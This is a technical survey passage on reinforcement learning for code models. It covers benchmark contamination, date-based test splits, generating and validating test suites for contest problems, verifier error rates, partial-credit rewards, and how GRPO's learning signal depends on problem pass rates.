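*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. The researchers searched for duplicates in all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining text for Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data. They retrieved candidates with an embedding search and used language models to judge them. They found at least one semantic duplicate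 for 75.9% of the Codeforces problems in their test set and for every problem in MBPP.

The Codeforces figure could be too low or too high. The first judge missed 30.4% of one type of Codeforces duplicate in a hand-labelled sample, and the search examined only the closest matches, so the researchers regard their figures as lower bounds. But the judge also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. With at least 100 pairs to judge per problem, even a 1% error rate would give about 63% of problems at least one false match. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many, though probably not all, of these errors.

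Checking only the closest match would have found far fewer duplicates, because the most similar training item was a semantic duplicate for only 28.4% of the Codeforces problems. High similarity did not guarantee a duplicate either, since between 15% and 40% of the sampled pairs with similarity above 0.8 were not duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues also applied published filtering methods to the Codeforces duplicates they had confirmed:

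| Method | Share of pairs removed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's match on 50-character passages | 6.52% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram overlap | 6.09% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% |
| MinHash at 0.8 with a 13-gram check | 0.09% |
| All of these together | 10.87% |

These percentages probably understate how well the methods work on raw data, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data and may have removed some of the easiest copies to find. The table still suggests that running several text filters one after another removes few semantic duplicates.

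To measure how duplicates affect scores, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on duplicates of half the problems in MBPP, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then tested it on the original problems from both halves. Exact duplicates raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the half whose duplicates were in the training data and by 9 points on the other half. Semantic duplicates raised it by 2 and 7 points respectively. Across their experiments, scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, so the model seems to have learned something specific to the benchmark. Semantic duplicates helped less on the problems they copied than on the others, which makes simple memorisation an unlikely explanation.

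Semantic duplicates at their natural rate, about four in every 10,000 training items, raised scores by 10 to 11 points on held-out items of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. This is weak evidence about code, because the fine-tuning experiments did not include Codeforces problems and used worked solutions rather than rewards. In reinforcement learning, the policy must find a solution itself before it can learn from success, so a semantic duplicate could have quite a different effect.

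Exact copies of test problems still get into data for reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in an Olmo dataset for reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

### Separating problems by date

If a benchmark problem was released after the developer collected the training data, the data cannot contain it in any wording or language. LiveCodeBench records the release date of each problem for this purpose. Version 6 covers May 2023 to April 2025, and *USA* (2026) describes the common practice of testing only on problems from a recent part of that period. Luo and colleagues reserved the problems from August 2024 to February 2025 for testing their 14-billion-parameter DeepCoder model. They also removed duplicates across their three training sources.

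Chang and colleagues supported their text comparisons by checking the problems' dates and origins. They found no LeetCode problems in their training set, and the AtCoder problems they found were older than those in LiveCodeBench. They acknowledge that these checks do not rule out rewritten or semantically equivalent problems.

The cut-off date has to apply to all the data that went into the model. The starting model may have been trained on newer problems during pretraining, and a stronger model used to write synthetic problems may also draw on them. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning reduces the effect of pretraining exposure, because both versions share it, but does not help when the reinforcement learning set itself contains benchmark problems.

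Benchmarks also become training data over time. Zhu and colleagues, for example, trained on LiveCodeBench V6. The DeepCoder set includes 600 LiveCodeBench problems, so a developer who trained on it and then tested on all 1,055 problems in version 6 could have trained on up to 57% of the benchmark. Testing only on later problems avoids this but leaves a smaller test. With 200 problems and a score near 60%, the standard error from sampling problems is about 3.5 percentage points, enough to hide many of the differences between training sets.

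A problem with a late publication date is also not necessarily new in substance. Contest authors reuse standard techniques, so next month's contest could include a standard pair-counting problem with a story about gifts and vouchers.

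## Checking that the tests accept right programs and reject wrong ones

After removing duplicates, developers check the tests. A test may accept a wrong program (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Both errors give the policy a misleading reward.

### Two error rates

The true positive rate is the share of right programs that the tests accept, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong programs that they reject. The false negative rate is 1 minus the true positive rate, and the false positive rate is 1 minus the true negative rate. For example, tests that reject 90% of wrong programs have a false positive rate of 10%.

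Suppose a developer has 20 old submissions to the pair-counting problem and the contest site's verdict on each. Ten are right. Of the ten wrong ones, six check every pair and are too slow, three give wrong answers even on short lists, and one uses the fast method but stores the total in a 32-bit integer. A suite of small tests accepts all ten right programs, so its true positive rate is 100%. It rejects only the three programs that fail on short lists, so its true negative rate is 30%.

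Adding random lists of 200,000 numbers catches the six slow programs and raises the true negative rate to 90%, but the 32-bit program still passes. If the numbers range from 1 to a billion, a random list of this length has on average at most about 20 pairs that sum to k, far too few to overflow a 32-bit integer. To catch this program, the developer needs a special input, such as 200,000 threes with k = 6.

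Now suppose three of the right programs print a space after the answer. The contest site ignores the space, but the developer's script compares the output character by character and rejects all three. The true positive rate falls to 70%, and the true negative rate stays the same.

Both errors occur in real training data. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an AtCoder problem that asks for the sum of the products of all pairs in a list of up to 200,000 numbers. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote a program that goes through every pair, which failed AtCoder's official tests but passed those in TACO because they were too small to reveal how slow it was. Another AtCoder problem asks for one number divided by another, to within 0.001. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote a correct program that printed ten decimal places, which passed the official tests but failed TACO's because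 TACO compares the output as text.

### How developers make missing tests

Developers usually have a language model help make replacements for the tests that contest sites withhold. The simplest approach is to ask the model for test inputs directly, but this gives small tests because a model cannot reliably write out a list of 200,000 numbers. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), tests made this way by Qwen3-32B, one of the best models compared, exposed only 43.8% of faulty programs and 21.2% of those that exceeded the time limit.

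Most recent methods therefore have the model write a generator, a short program that produces inputs. In *CodeContests+*, the generator takes settings such as the size and type of input, and the model writes about 20 commands that run it with different settings to cover small, large and unusual cases. Running each command once gives an average of 25 tests per problem, and running each five times with different random seeds gives 98.

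HardTests used GPT-4o to make several kinds of test input. GPT-4o wrote ten small inputs directly, and it wrote generators that produced 20 random ones. Problems with answers such as "Yes" and "No" got ten inputs for each answer instead of the 20 random ones, because nearly all the random inputs might have the answer "No", and a program that always prints "No" would then pass. GPT-4o also described incorrect programs that a contestant might write, and wrote generators for inputs that would make them fail.

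These targeted inputs can catch slow programs that large random inputs miss. In another of the AtCoder problems, a player walks to the right along a row of squares and stops when the next square is higher. The program must find the longest possible walk. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote a program that simulates the walk from every square. On random heights, most walks ended after a step or two, so the program ran quickly and passed. On 100,000 squares that get steadily lower, every walk continued to the end, so the program needed about 5 billion steps and failed.

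The next step is to check each input with a validator, a program that tests whether the input follows the rules in the problem statement. If an input for pair counting gives a count of five numbers but lists only four, a correct program may crash. Many tests in the original CodeContests came from randomly altering existing inputs, which often breaks such rules. When *CodeContests+* ran its validators on 1.18 million of these tests, only 67.1% passed.

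A language model also writes the validator, which can therefore contain mistakes too. *CodeContests+* runs each validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which it should accept, and sends any error back to the model for correction. This catches validators that are too strict but not ones that omit a rule, because the samples obey all the rules.

Developers then get the correct output for each valid input by running reference solutions, usually programs that a contest site has accepted. Because some supposed solutions are wrong, He and colleagues collected up to eight per problem and required two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. They tried to make tests for 32,500 problems and succeeded for 81.9%. For 6.6% of the problems, every reference solution was faulty, and for another 5.9%, no outputs passed the agreement rule. The calls to GPT-4o cost an average of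 $0.23 per problem.

When a newly invented problem has no reference solution, a slow program can supply the answers for small inputs. For pair counting, the program that checks every pair would work well because it is simple and easy to get right. In an experiment on 165 AtCoder problems, He and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the slow programs. They added one test of maximum size, which a program passed if it printed anything before the time limit. The resulting tests accepted 17.7% of wrong programs, compared with 32.5% for AceCoder, an earlier method in which a model writes the inputs and outputs itself. Both methods rejected between 2% and 3% of right programs.

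GPT-4o also wrote a checker for the 25.4% of HardTests problems that needed one.

The last step is to try the tests on submissions already known to be right or wrong. *CodeContests+* did this on the largest scale, with 1.72 million human submissions to 10,166 problems. It used up to 100 right and 100 wrong submissions per problem, which required more than 300 million program runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores. It then formed a high-quality subset from the problems whose tests accepted at least 90% of the right submissions and rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones.

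These rates are less reliable when they are based on fewer submissions. With 100 correct submissions and a true positive rate of 0.9, the standard error is 3 percentage points. Some problems had only ten correct submissions, which gives a standard error of about 9.5 points at the same rate. A few problems in the high-quality subset are probably there by chance.

### Using faulty programs to find better tests

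A developer can also start with faulty programs and look for tests that expose their mistakes. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, had a language model write many attempts at each problem and kept those that passed some of the existing tests but not all. These programs are nearly right, so their mistakes are harder to catch. If several failed exactly the same tests, the researchers kept only one.

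They then showed batches of these programs to a language model and asked for inputs that would make at least one fail. A validator checked the inputs, and a reference solution produced the expected outputs. They grouped the tests by which faulty programs they caught and picked tests from different groups. For pair counting, 30 large random lists would all catch the slow program and fall into one group. The list of 200,000 threes would also catch the 32-bit program, so it would probably fall into a different group and be more likely to be picked.

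Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to write tests. The model receives a problem and a faulty program, and earns most of its reward for writing a test that has the correct expected output and that the program fails. When it succeeds, the system looks for another faulty program that passes the new test, so the mistakes become harder to find as training continues. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model exposed the fault with 37.0% of its tests, compared with 16.2% for UTGen, an earlier model of the same size trained on fixed examples. The task is demanding because the model must work out the correct output itself, whereas a developer with a reference solution can get it by running that solution.

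Faulty programs are also useful for measuring tests. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues had models of different sizes imitate programmers of different skill levels. They report that their tests rejected 93% to 95% of the resulting wrong programs. This rate doesn't measure false negatives, which are correct programs that the tests reject. It also depends on which mistakes the models made, so the tests may do worse on mistakes that the policy makes later in training.

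Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, reran the human submissions in CodeContests. They had a language model write ten input generators per problem, drew 15 inputs from each, and kept those on which the human solutions agreed. This added 430,215 correctness tests. When a submission labeled correct failed a new test, it was not always clear whether the test was invalid, the label was wrong, or the problem was unsuited to this kind of grading. The researchers removed doubtful tests, submissions and problems, which reduced the set from 12,275 problems to 2,723. They accepted losing some sound problems to get more reliable labels.

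### How often existing tests are wrong

*CodeContests+* found more than 4,000 problems in the original CodeContests, about 40% of those it examined, whose tests rejected at least 90% of the right submissions. Such problems can look extremely hard even when the policy solves them. Most of the errors came from invalid inputs and missing checkers. Compared with the original tests, a new set of about 98 tests per problem almost doubled the number of problems whose tests accepted at least 90% of right submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. Even the smallest version, with an average of 25 tests per problem, yielded over 80% more such problems than the original, which had about four times as many tests.

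He and colleagues measured precision, which is the share of accepted programs that are really right, and recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. They compared three sets of tests on AtCoder and Codeforces problems, using official AtCoder tests and Codeforces verdicts to establish which programs were right. These are the results for the hardest problems:

| Who wrote the programs | Tests | Precision | Recall |
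|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | TACO | 17.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeContests | 10.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HardTests | 55.9% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | TACO | 63.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 57.7% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o | HardTests | 82.4% | 96.4% |
| People | TACO | 62.2% | 73.8% |
| People | CodeContests | 56.8% | 79.9% |
| People | HardTests | 64.2% | 89.4% |

On the hardest Codeforces problems alone, TACO's precision for the 7-billion-parameter model was 9.8%, so about 90% of the programs that passed were wrong. Precision also depends on how many right programs there were to accept, and this model wrote very few, so the figure does not mean that TACO accepted 90% of all wrong programs. The model's recall figures of 90%, 95% and 100% suggest that it wrote only about 20 right programs at this level across both sites, so those figures are rough estimates.

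Precision and recall imply that TACO's tests accepted about five and a half times as many of the 7-billion-parameter model's wrong programs as HardTests did. The difference was much smaller on programs written by people. He et al. attribute this partly to slow programs, which made up 30.0% of the wrong programs from the three models they tested but only 14.9% of the wrong human submissions. A true negative rate measured on human submissions, as in *CodeContests+*, may therefore overstate how well tests reject a language model's wrong programs.

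On the 7-billion-parameter model's programs, the small inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly gave an average precision of 42.4% across all difficulty levels. Adding random inputs raised it to 64.7%, and adding inputs aimed at particular mistakes raised it to 79.2%. Recall fell only from 92.3% to 91.7%.

### Why wrong rewards matter most on hard problems

Tests that reward mostly right programs from a strong model can reward mostly wrong ones from a weak model. Suppose a weak model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and the tests accept every right program and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the tests accept all 50 right programs and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. The measured pass rate is 14.5% instead of 5%, and about two thirds of the rewarded programs are wrong.

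In general, if p is the true share of right attempts,

$$\text{measured pass rate} = p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}$$

where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. With the same tests, the results for other values of p are:

| True pass rate | Measured pass rate | Rewarded programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 9% |
| 20% | 28.0% | 29% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 66% |
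| 1% | 10.9% | 91% |
| 0% | 10.0% | 100% |

The high-quality subset of *CodeContests+* allows a false positive rate of at most 10% for each problem. Tests at that limit work well when half of the policy's attempts are correct, but when only one in a hundred is correct, about nine out of ten rewards go to wrong programs.

The calculation assumes that every wrong program has the same chance of passing, but programs with the same mistake tend to pass or fail a test suite together. Small tests for pair counting accept every slow program, while another problem's tests may accept no wrong programs. An average false positive rate of 10% may therefore mean that most problems have few false positives and some have many.

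GRPO can make such a mistake more common. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at pair counting. One uses the fast method, three check every pair, and four give wrong answers even on small tests. With sound tests, the fast program gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. With only small tests, the fast program and the three slow ones get +1 and the other four get −1, so the update reinforces the slow method three times as often as the fast one. The measured reward may rise over the following steps because the policy has learned to write more slow programs.

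If each of the eight programs used either the fast or the slow method, small tests would accept them all. The policy would then get no signal to prefer the fast method. The problem would also appear too easy, so a developer might remove it even though the policy often fails to solve it.

### What better tests do to training

He et al. trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO in two runs on the same set of about 5,000 contest problems. One run used TACO's tests and the other used HardTests, with all other settings the same. They chose the best version from the first 100 steps of each run and tested it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems in C++. Pass@1 was 38.5% before training, 37.0% after training with TACO's tests, and 39.4% after training with HardTests.

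These differences are small for a benchmark of 105 problems, where the standard error from the choice of problems is nearly 5 percentage points. The change in pass@10 was larger. The original model scored 56.2%, equivalent to 59 problems. Training with TACO's tests raised this to 60 problems, and training with HardTests raised it to 68. Both runs used the same training problems, so those cannot explain the difference, but chance could, because there was only one run of each.

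Another experiment by the same researchers shows how noisy such results can be. They fine-tuned three versions of the model on its own attempts at about 5,000 problems, one using only accepted programs, one using only rejected programs and one using a random selection. Pass@1 was 36.0% for the accepted set, 34.0% for the rejected set and 32.8% for the random set, all lower than the original model's score. The random set should have scored between the other two if correctness were all that mattered.

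*CodeContests+* fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on reasoning examples, then trained it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to compare the new tests with the original CodeContests tests. Pass@1 was measured on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025 and averaged over 15 attempts per problem. It was higher with the new tests at every difficulty level, by 0.7 percentage points on easy problems, 2.6 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones.

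The tests alone may not have caused this gain. The paper says in one place that both runs used the same problems, but in another that the run with the new tests used the high-quality subset. If the second account is correct, the runs differed in their problems as well as their tests.

Zhang and colleagues separated more of the possible causes. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on about 3,300 moderately difficult problems from *CodeContests+*, with about 40 tests per problem in every run. The table gives scores on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to January 2025. "All or nothing" is the usual pass-or-fail reward, and the partial-credit reward gives a small bonus for passing some tests.

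| Tests | All or nothing | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| HardTests method | 65.25 | |
| *CodeContests+* | 65.41 | 66.30 |
| Inputs written directly by a language model | 65.75 | |
| New tests from faulty programs, without selection for variety | 66.82 | |
| Existing tests, selected for variety | 66.91 | |
| New tests and selection for variety | 67.84 | 68.39 |
| New tests and selection, without the validator | 66.02 | 67.21 |

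Compared with the *CodeContests+* tests, new tests and selecting tests for variety each added about 1.5 points alone, and 2.4 points together. Selecting for variety used existing tests, so a developer may gain almost as much from choosing existing tests well as from making new ones. But gains this small could partly be chance, because six months of LiveCodeBench contain only a few hundred problems. Comparing models on the same problems removes some of this noise.

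The HardTests method did no better than the *CodeContests+* tests in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, although it beat TACO's tests in the one by He and colleagues. TACO's tests were a weaker baseline. Zhang and colleagues also used their own version of the method, with a limit on the number of tests, and a model eight times as large. Replacing very poor tests may help more than improving reasonable ones.

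Ye and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on problems from a verified version of TACO. They report average improvements of 3% to 5% on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench from adding their own tests to problems that had too few. Tests taken from contest sites gave roughly the same results. Gains on HumanEval and MBPP are weaker evidence about contest problems because those benchmarks consist of short exercises.

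### Choosing which tests to keep and run

Checking that a problem's official solution passes all its tests is common and quickly reveals many invalid inputs and wrong expected outputs, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the tests reject right programs or accept wrong ones. If the tests reject 30% of right programs, an official solution that resembles a typical right submission still has a 70% chance of passing, and tests that accept every program will always accept the official solution. Running several right solutions and several wrong ones gives a much better estimate of both error rates.

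Luo and colleagues also required at least five tests per problem for DeepCoder. They found that with fewer tests, the model was more likely to learn to recognise common tests and print memorised answers. If the only test for pair counting were the sample list 1, 5, 3, 3, 3 with k = 6, a program that always printed 4 would pass. Ye and colleagues found about 4,000 problems with five tests or fewer in the verified version of TACO, so requiring a minimum can exclude a large part of a dataset. A minimum does not guarantee good tests, since the slow pair-counting program would still pass five tests that used short lists.

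Running many tests takes time, but a verifier that gives no partial credit can stop at the first failure. He and colleagues needed about 5.1 seconds to test each program on one processor, with an average of 39 tests per problem. They considered this negligible compared with the time spent generating programs and updating the model.

Some problems have hundreds of tests, so Luo and colleagues ran only the 15 longest inputs. This is good at catching slow programs but can miss other mistakes. For pair counting, a list of 200,000 random numbers up to a billion takes about 2 million characters, while a list of 200,000 threes takes only 400,000. If the problem had 15 or more such random lists, the rule would drop the list of threes and accept the 32-bit program. It would also drop very short inputs, such as a list with a single number.

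Ye and colleagues keep some of the shortest inputs as well as the longest, then add others at random. They also favour tests that catch wrong programs. Ordinary measures of software testing, such as how many lines of a program the tests run, did not work well for them on contest problems. For example, a slow program can run every line on a list of three numbers and still finish quickly.

For Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues used a fixed sample of 50 tests. Random sampling can easily leave out a test that catches a rare mistake. If only one of 200 tests exposes the 32-bit program, a sample of 50 misses it 75% of the time. If five tests expose it, the sample misses all five about 23% of the time. Drawing a new sample at every step would sometimes catch the mistake, but the same program would then earn 1 at some steps and 0 at others. With a fixed sample, identical programs get the same verdict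 as long as their running times are stable. The developer can also check that sample once against known programs before training.

Developers can drop more tests from a suite when many of them catch the same mistakes. He et al. randomly removed 60% of the tests for 500 AtCoder problems. Precision fell by only 0.63% for the official tests, which overlapped heavily, but by 5.94% for the generated HardTests suite. Dropping tests at random is therefore riskier for a generated suite with less overlap.

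### When stricter tests reject right programs

Tests with larger and stranger inputs catch more mistakes, but they can also reject correct programs. He et al. give the example of a Codeforces problem, *Fools and Roads*, which involves paths through a network of up to 100,000 cities. They had four programs that gave correct answers, but three were too slow. Their tests rejected the three slow programs, but they also rejected the fast one because the time limit was too tight for their computer. Tests from another method, SymPrompt, had at most eight cities and accepted all four programs.

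On 163 programs written by GPT-4o, the stricter tests had a precision of 95.8% and a recall of 90.7%, compared with 62.3% and 94.7% for SymPrompt's tests. Slightly smaller inputs, or processors that match the contest site's, might recover some of the lost recall.

Timing errors can also come from the training system. When Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs on the machines running the training, the programs' speed rankings against human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average. A tight time limit on such machines could reject a right program at one training step and accept it at the next. Running the tests on separate machines made the timings much more stable.

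Whether stricter tests help depends partly on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose a change to the tests lowers the false positive rate from 10% to 5% but raises the false negative rate from 0% to 5%. If the policy solves 5% of 1,000 attempts, the change removes 47.5 rewards for wrong programs and only 2.5 for right ones. If it solves 80%, the change removes 10 rewards for wrong programs and 40 for right ones. Strict tests are therefore most useful on problems the policy rarely solves, while false negatives are the larger concern on problems it usually solves.

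Adding tests can increase false negatives even when each test is fairly reliable, because one bad test is enough to reject a correct program. Zhang and colleagues found that their validators rejected about 30% of the generated tests and that about 10% of the accepted ones were invalid. If the invalid tests were spread evenly and each rejected all correct programs, a correct program would have only a 1.5% chance of passing 40 tests. Training would hardly have worked under those conditions, so the invalid tests must have been concentrated in certain problems or many of them must have been harmless. For example, an input list with one number too many breaks the rules of a pair-counting problem, but most correct programs will still give the expected answer.

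Removing the validator still lowered the score with an all-or-nothing reward from 67.84 to 66.02, which cancelled most of the gain from the new tests.

Zhang and colleagues also used partial credit to reduce the damage from bad tests. A program that passes every test gets a reward of 1.1, and one that passes none gets −0.1. Any other program gets a tenth of the fraction of tests it passes. Suppose the pair-counting problem has 40 tests, one of which is invalid and rejects every program. Two fast programs pass 39 tests and get 0.0975 each, while six slow ones pass 24 and get 0.06 each. An all-or-nothing reward would give all eight programs 0, so the policy would learn nothing from them. With partial credit, GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which gives the fast programs an advantage of +1.73 and the slow ones −0.58. Sound tests with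 an all-or-nothing reward would give the same advantages.

This may explain why the size of the bonus mattered little in their experiments. Scores were stable when the factor was set between 0.05 and 0.20 instead of 0.1. Partial credit added 0.55 points with the validator and 1.19 without it, which is consistent with partial credit helping more when the tests contain more errors.

But the same calculation magnifies differences between wrong programs. If none of the eight attempts used the fast method, two slow programs could get an advantage of +1.73 if the other six failed more tests. The policy would then learn to write the slow program. Luo and colleagues gave no partial credit because they wanted to avoid this kind of outcome. Partial credit is thus easier to justify when a developer suspects that the tests reject right programs than when the tests are sound and the policy hasn't found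 a solution yet.

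## Why a problem's pass rate decides how much it teaches

Even with perfect tests, the policy learns nothing from a zero-variance group, in which all the rollouts get the same reward. The chance that a group is mixed, with at least one success and one failure, depends on the problem's pass rate.

### The chance of a mixed group

Suppose each attempt at pair counting succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All G attempts succeed with probability pᴳ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. These outcomes exclude each other, so

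$$P(\text{zero variance}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

and the chance of a mixed group is 1 minus this. With G = 8 and p = 0.2, eight failures have a probability of 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.168 and eight successes a probability of about 0.000003. About 83% of groups are therefore mixed. The table gives the chance for other pass rates and group sizes:

| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.875 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
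| 20% or 80% | 0.589 | 0.832 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.344 | 0.570 | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.185 | 0.337 | 0.560 | 0.962 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.039 | 0.077 | 0.149 | 0.474 |

In groups of eight attempts, the chance of getting both passes and failures stays above 94% for any pass rate from 30% to 70%, so a rough estimate of the pass rate is good enough in that range. The chance falls quickly as the pass rate approaches 0% or 100%, and is the same at 5% as at 95%.

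Zero-variance groups can take up much of a training run. In *Prompts Live on an Arc*, Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on randomly chosen mathematics problems, with a group of eight attempts at each. Only 47% of the groups contained both correct and incorrect attempts.

Larger groups widen the range of useful pass rates. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, a study of an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions and tool use, turn the formula into cut-offs. They choose τ, the highest acceptable chance of a zero-variance group, and solve (1 − p)ᴳ = τ, leaving out the tiny chance that every attempt at a hard problem succeeds. The lowest useful pass rate is then

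$$p_{\min} = 1 - \tau^{1/G} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{G}$$

and the highest is 1 minus this. If a developer accepts zero variance in half of the groups, the lowest useful pass rate is 8.3% for groups of 8, 4.2% for groups of 16 and 1.1% for groups of 64. Each doubling of the group size roughly halves it.

Hard problems still take many rollouts to produce a signal, even with large groups. A developer could use 64 rollouts for one group of 64 on a single problem or for eight groups of 8, each on a different problem. If all the problems have a pass rate of 1%, the large group has a 47% chance of being mixed (containing both passes and failures), while the eight small groups yield 0.62 mixed groups on average. At a pass rate of 50%, the large group and nearly all the small ones will almost certainly be mixed. With a fixed number of rollouts, larger groups make a signal from a particular hard problem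 more likely but cover fewer problems.

### How often and how strongly

The chance of a mixed group measures how often a problem gives a signal. The strength of that signal depends on whether the trainer divides advantages by the standard deviation.

One measure of strength is the sum of the squared advantages in a group. Squaring stops the positive and negative advantages from cancelling. Suppose m of the G rollouts succeed and the trainer only subtracts the mean. Each success then has an advantage of 1 − m/G and each failure has −m/G, so the total is

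$$m\left(1-\frac{m}{G}\right)^2 + (G-m)\left(\frac{m}{G}\right)^2 = \frac{m(G-m)}{G}$$

In a group of eight, this is 0.875 for one success and 2 for four successes. Its expected value at pass rate p, including groups where m is 0 or G, is (G − 1)p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5.

Division by the standard deviation removes the difference between mixed groups. The standard deviation of the rewards is √(m(G − m))/G, so dividing by it divides the total of the squares by m(G − m)/G², which leaves exactly G. A group of eight with one success therefore has the same total, 8, as a group with four. (With the sample standard deviation that Sha and colleagues use, the total is 7 in both cases.) The average for a problem is then G times the chance of a mixed group. For G = 8:

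| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group | Average total without division | Average total with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.992 | 1.75 | 7.94 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.832 | 1.12 | 6.66 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.570 | 0.63 | 4.56 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.337 | 0.33 | 2.69 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.077 | 0.07 | 0.62 |

The two columns of totals are on different scales, but we can compare how fast they fall. Without division, the total drops by a factor of 5.3 as the pass rate falls from 50% to 5%, because mixed groups become 2.9 times rarer and those that occur are 1.8 times weaker. With division, the total drops by a factor of only 2.9, because mixed groups become rarer but not weaker.

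Two groups can have the same total squared advantage but very different contributions from each rollout. With four successes in eight, every rollout has an advantage of +1 or −1 and contributes 1 to the total of 8. With one success, the correct program gets +2.65 and contributes 7 of the 8, while the seven failures share the rest. In a group of 64, a lone success would get +7.94. At a pass rate of 5%, 83% of mixed groups of eight have only one success, so most updates from such a problem depend on a single program.

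Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, trained small models on mathematics without this division because it inflates the advantages of rare successes. He gives two reasons to aim for a success rate p near 50%. The variance of the rewards, p(1 − p), is largest there, and so is the number of pairs of one right and one wrong rollout. Eight rollouts give 16 such pairs if four are right, but 7 if one is right. He adds that "Neither argument is a proof".

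### What the average update does

Squared advantages measure how heavily the trainer weights the rollouts, which is only loosely related to how much the policy improves. Okonkwo and colleagues therefore work out the average update itself. Let ∇p be the change to the model's parameters that raises a problem's pass rate fastest. For a group with m successes, the average update with division is

$$\frac{\sqrt{m(G-m)}}{G}\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

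Without division, the average over all m is ∇p times (G − 1)/G, whatever the pass rate. Training then optimizes the average pass rate across problems, so an increase from 5% to 6% counts as much as one from 50% to 51%.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards gives more weight to problems with pass rates near 0% or 100%. In groups of eight, the factor that multiplies ∇p, the gradient of the pass rate, is 1.86 at a pass rate of 50% and 2.47 at 5%, so a percentage point gained on the harder problem counts for about a third more. In very large groups, the factor approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at 50% and 4.6 at 5%.

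Okonkwo and colleagues describe this with a different scale for pass rates, the arc length ψ = arcsin √p. It comes from the Fisher–Rao distance, which measures how easily two pass rates can be told apart from a fixed number of attempts. On this scale, the step from 1% to 5% is as long as the step from 50% to about 62%. They prove that GRPO with division pushes every problem along this scale with nearly the same force, except close to 0% and 100%, where most groups have zero variance.

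A problem with a 20% pass rate gets almost as strong a push along the arc as one at 50%, which weakens the usual case for middling difficulty. But middling problems still waste fewer rollouts, and their pass rates are easier to move. Okonkwo and colleagues use a model of training in which a general improvement raises the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount on every problem. A rise of 0.66 would lift a 50% pass rate to 66%, but a 5% pass rate only to 9%.

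The best pass rate to target also depends on which metric the developer wants to improve. Raising a problem's pass rate from 5% to 10% adds 16 percentage points to its pass@4, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds only 2. A step along the arc adds most to pass@k when the pass rate is 1/(2k), which is 50% for pass@1, 25% for pass@2 and 12.5% for pass@4.

Okonkwo and colleagues tested this by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on mathematics problems near a fixed target pass rate. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

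| Target pass rate | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 44.61 | 64.9 | 72% |
| 75% | 45.43 | 66.1 | 85% |
| 50% | 46.28 | 67.6 | 88% |
| 33.3% | 46.47 | 68.6 | 84% |
| 25% | 46.31 | 69.3 | 78% |
| 12.5% | 45.62 | 69.8 | 63% |
| 6.25% | 44.35 | 68.9 | 47% |
| None (random choice) | 44.08 | 66.3 | 47% |

Targets from 25% to 50% gave pass@1 scores within 0.2 points of each other, a smaller difference than the standard deviation of about 0.3 between repeated runs of the researchers' main method. Lower targets did better on pass@16, as the theory predicts, until mixed groups became too rare.

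The formula for mixed groups gives the same result for pass rates of 25% and 75%, but the 25% target scored 0.9 points higher on pass@1 than the 75% target, even though fewer of its groups were mixed. *DRIFT* suggests this may be because a success on a hard problem gives the policy a specific answer that works, while a failure on an easy one only gives it an answer to avoid. When an update makes a wrong answer less likely, it spreads the lost probability over the other answers, right or wrong, in proportion to how likely they already were.

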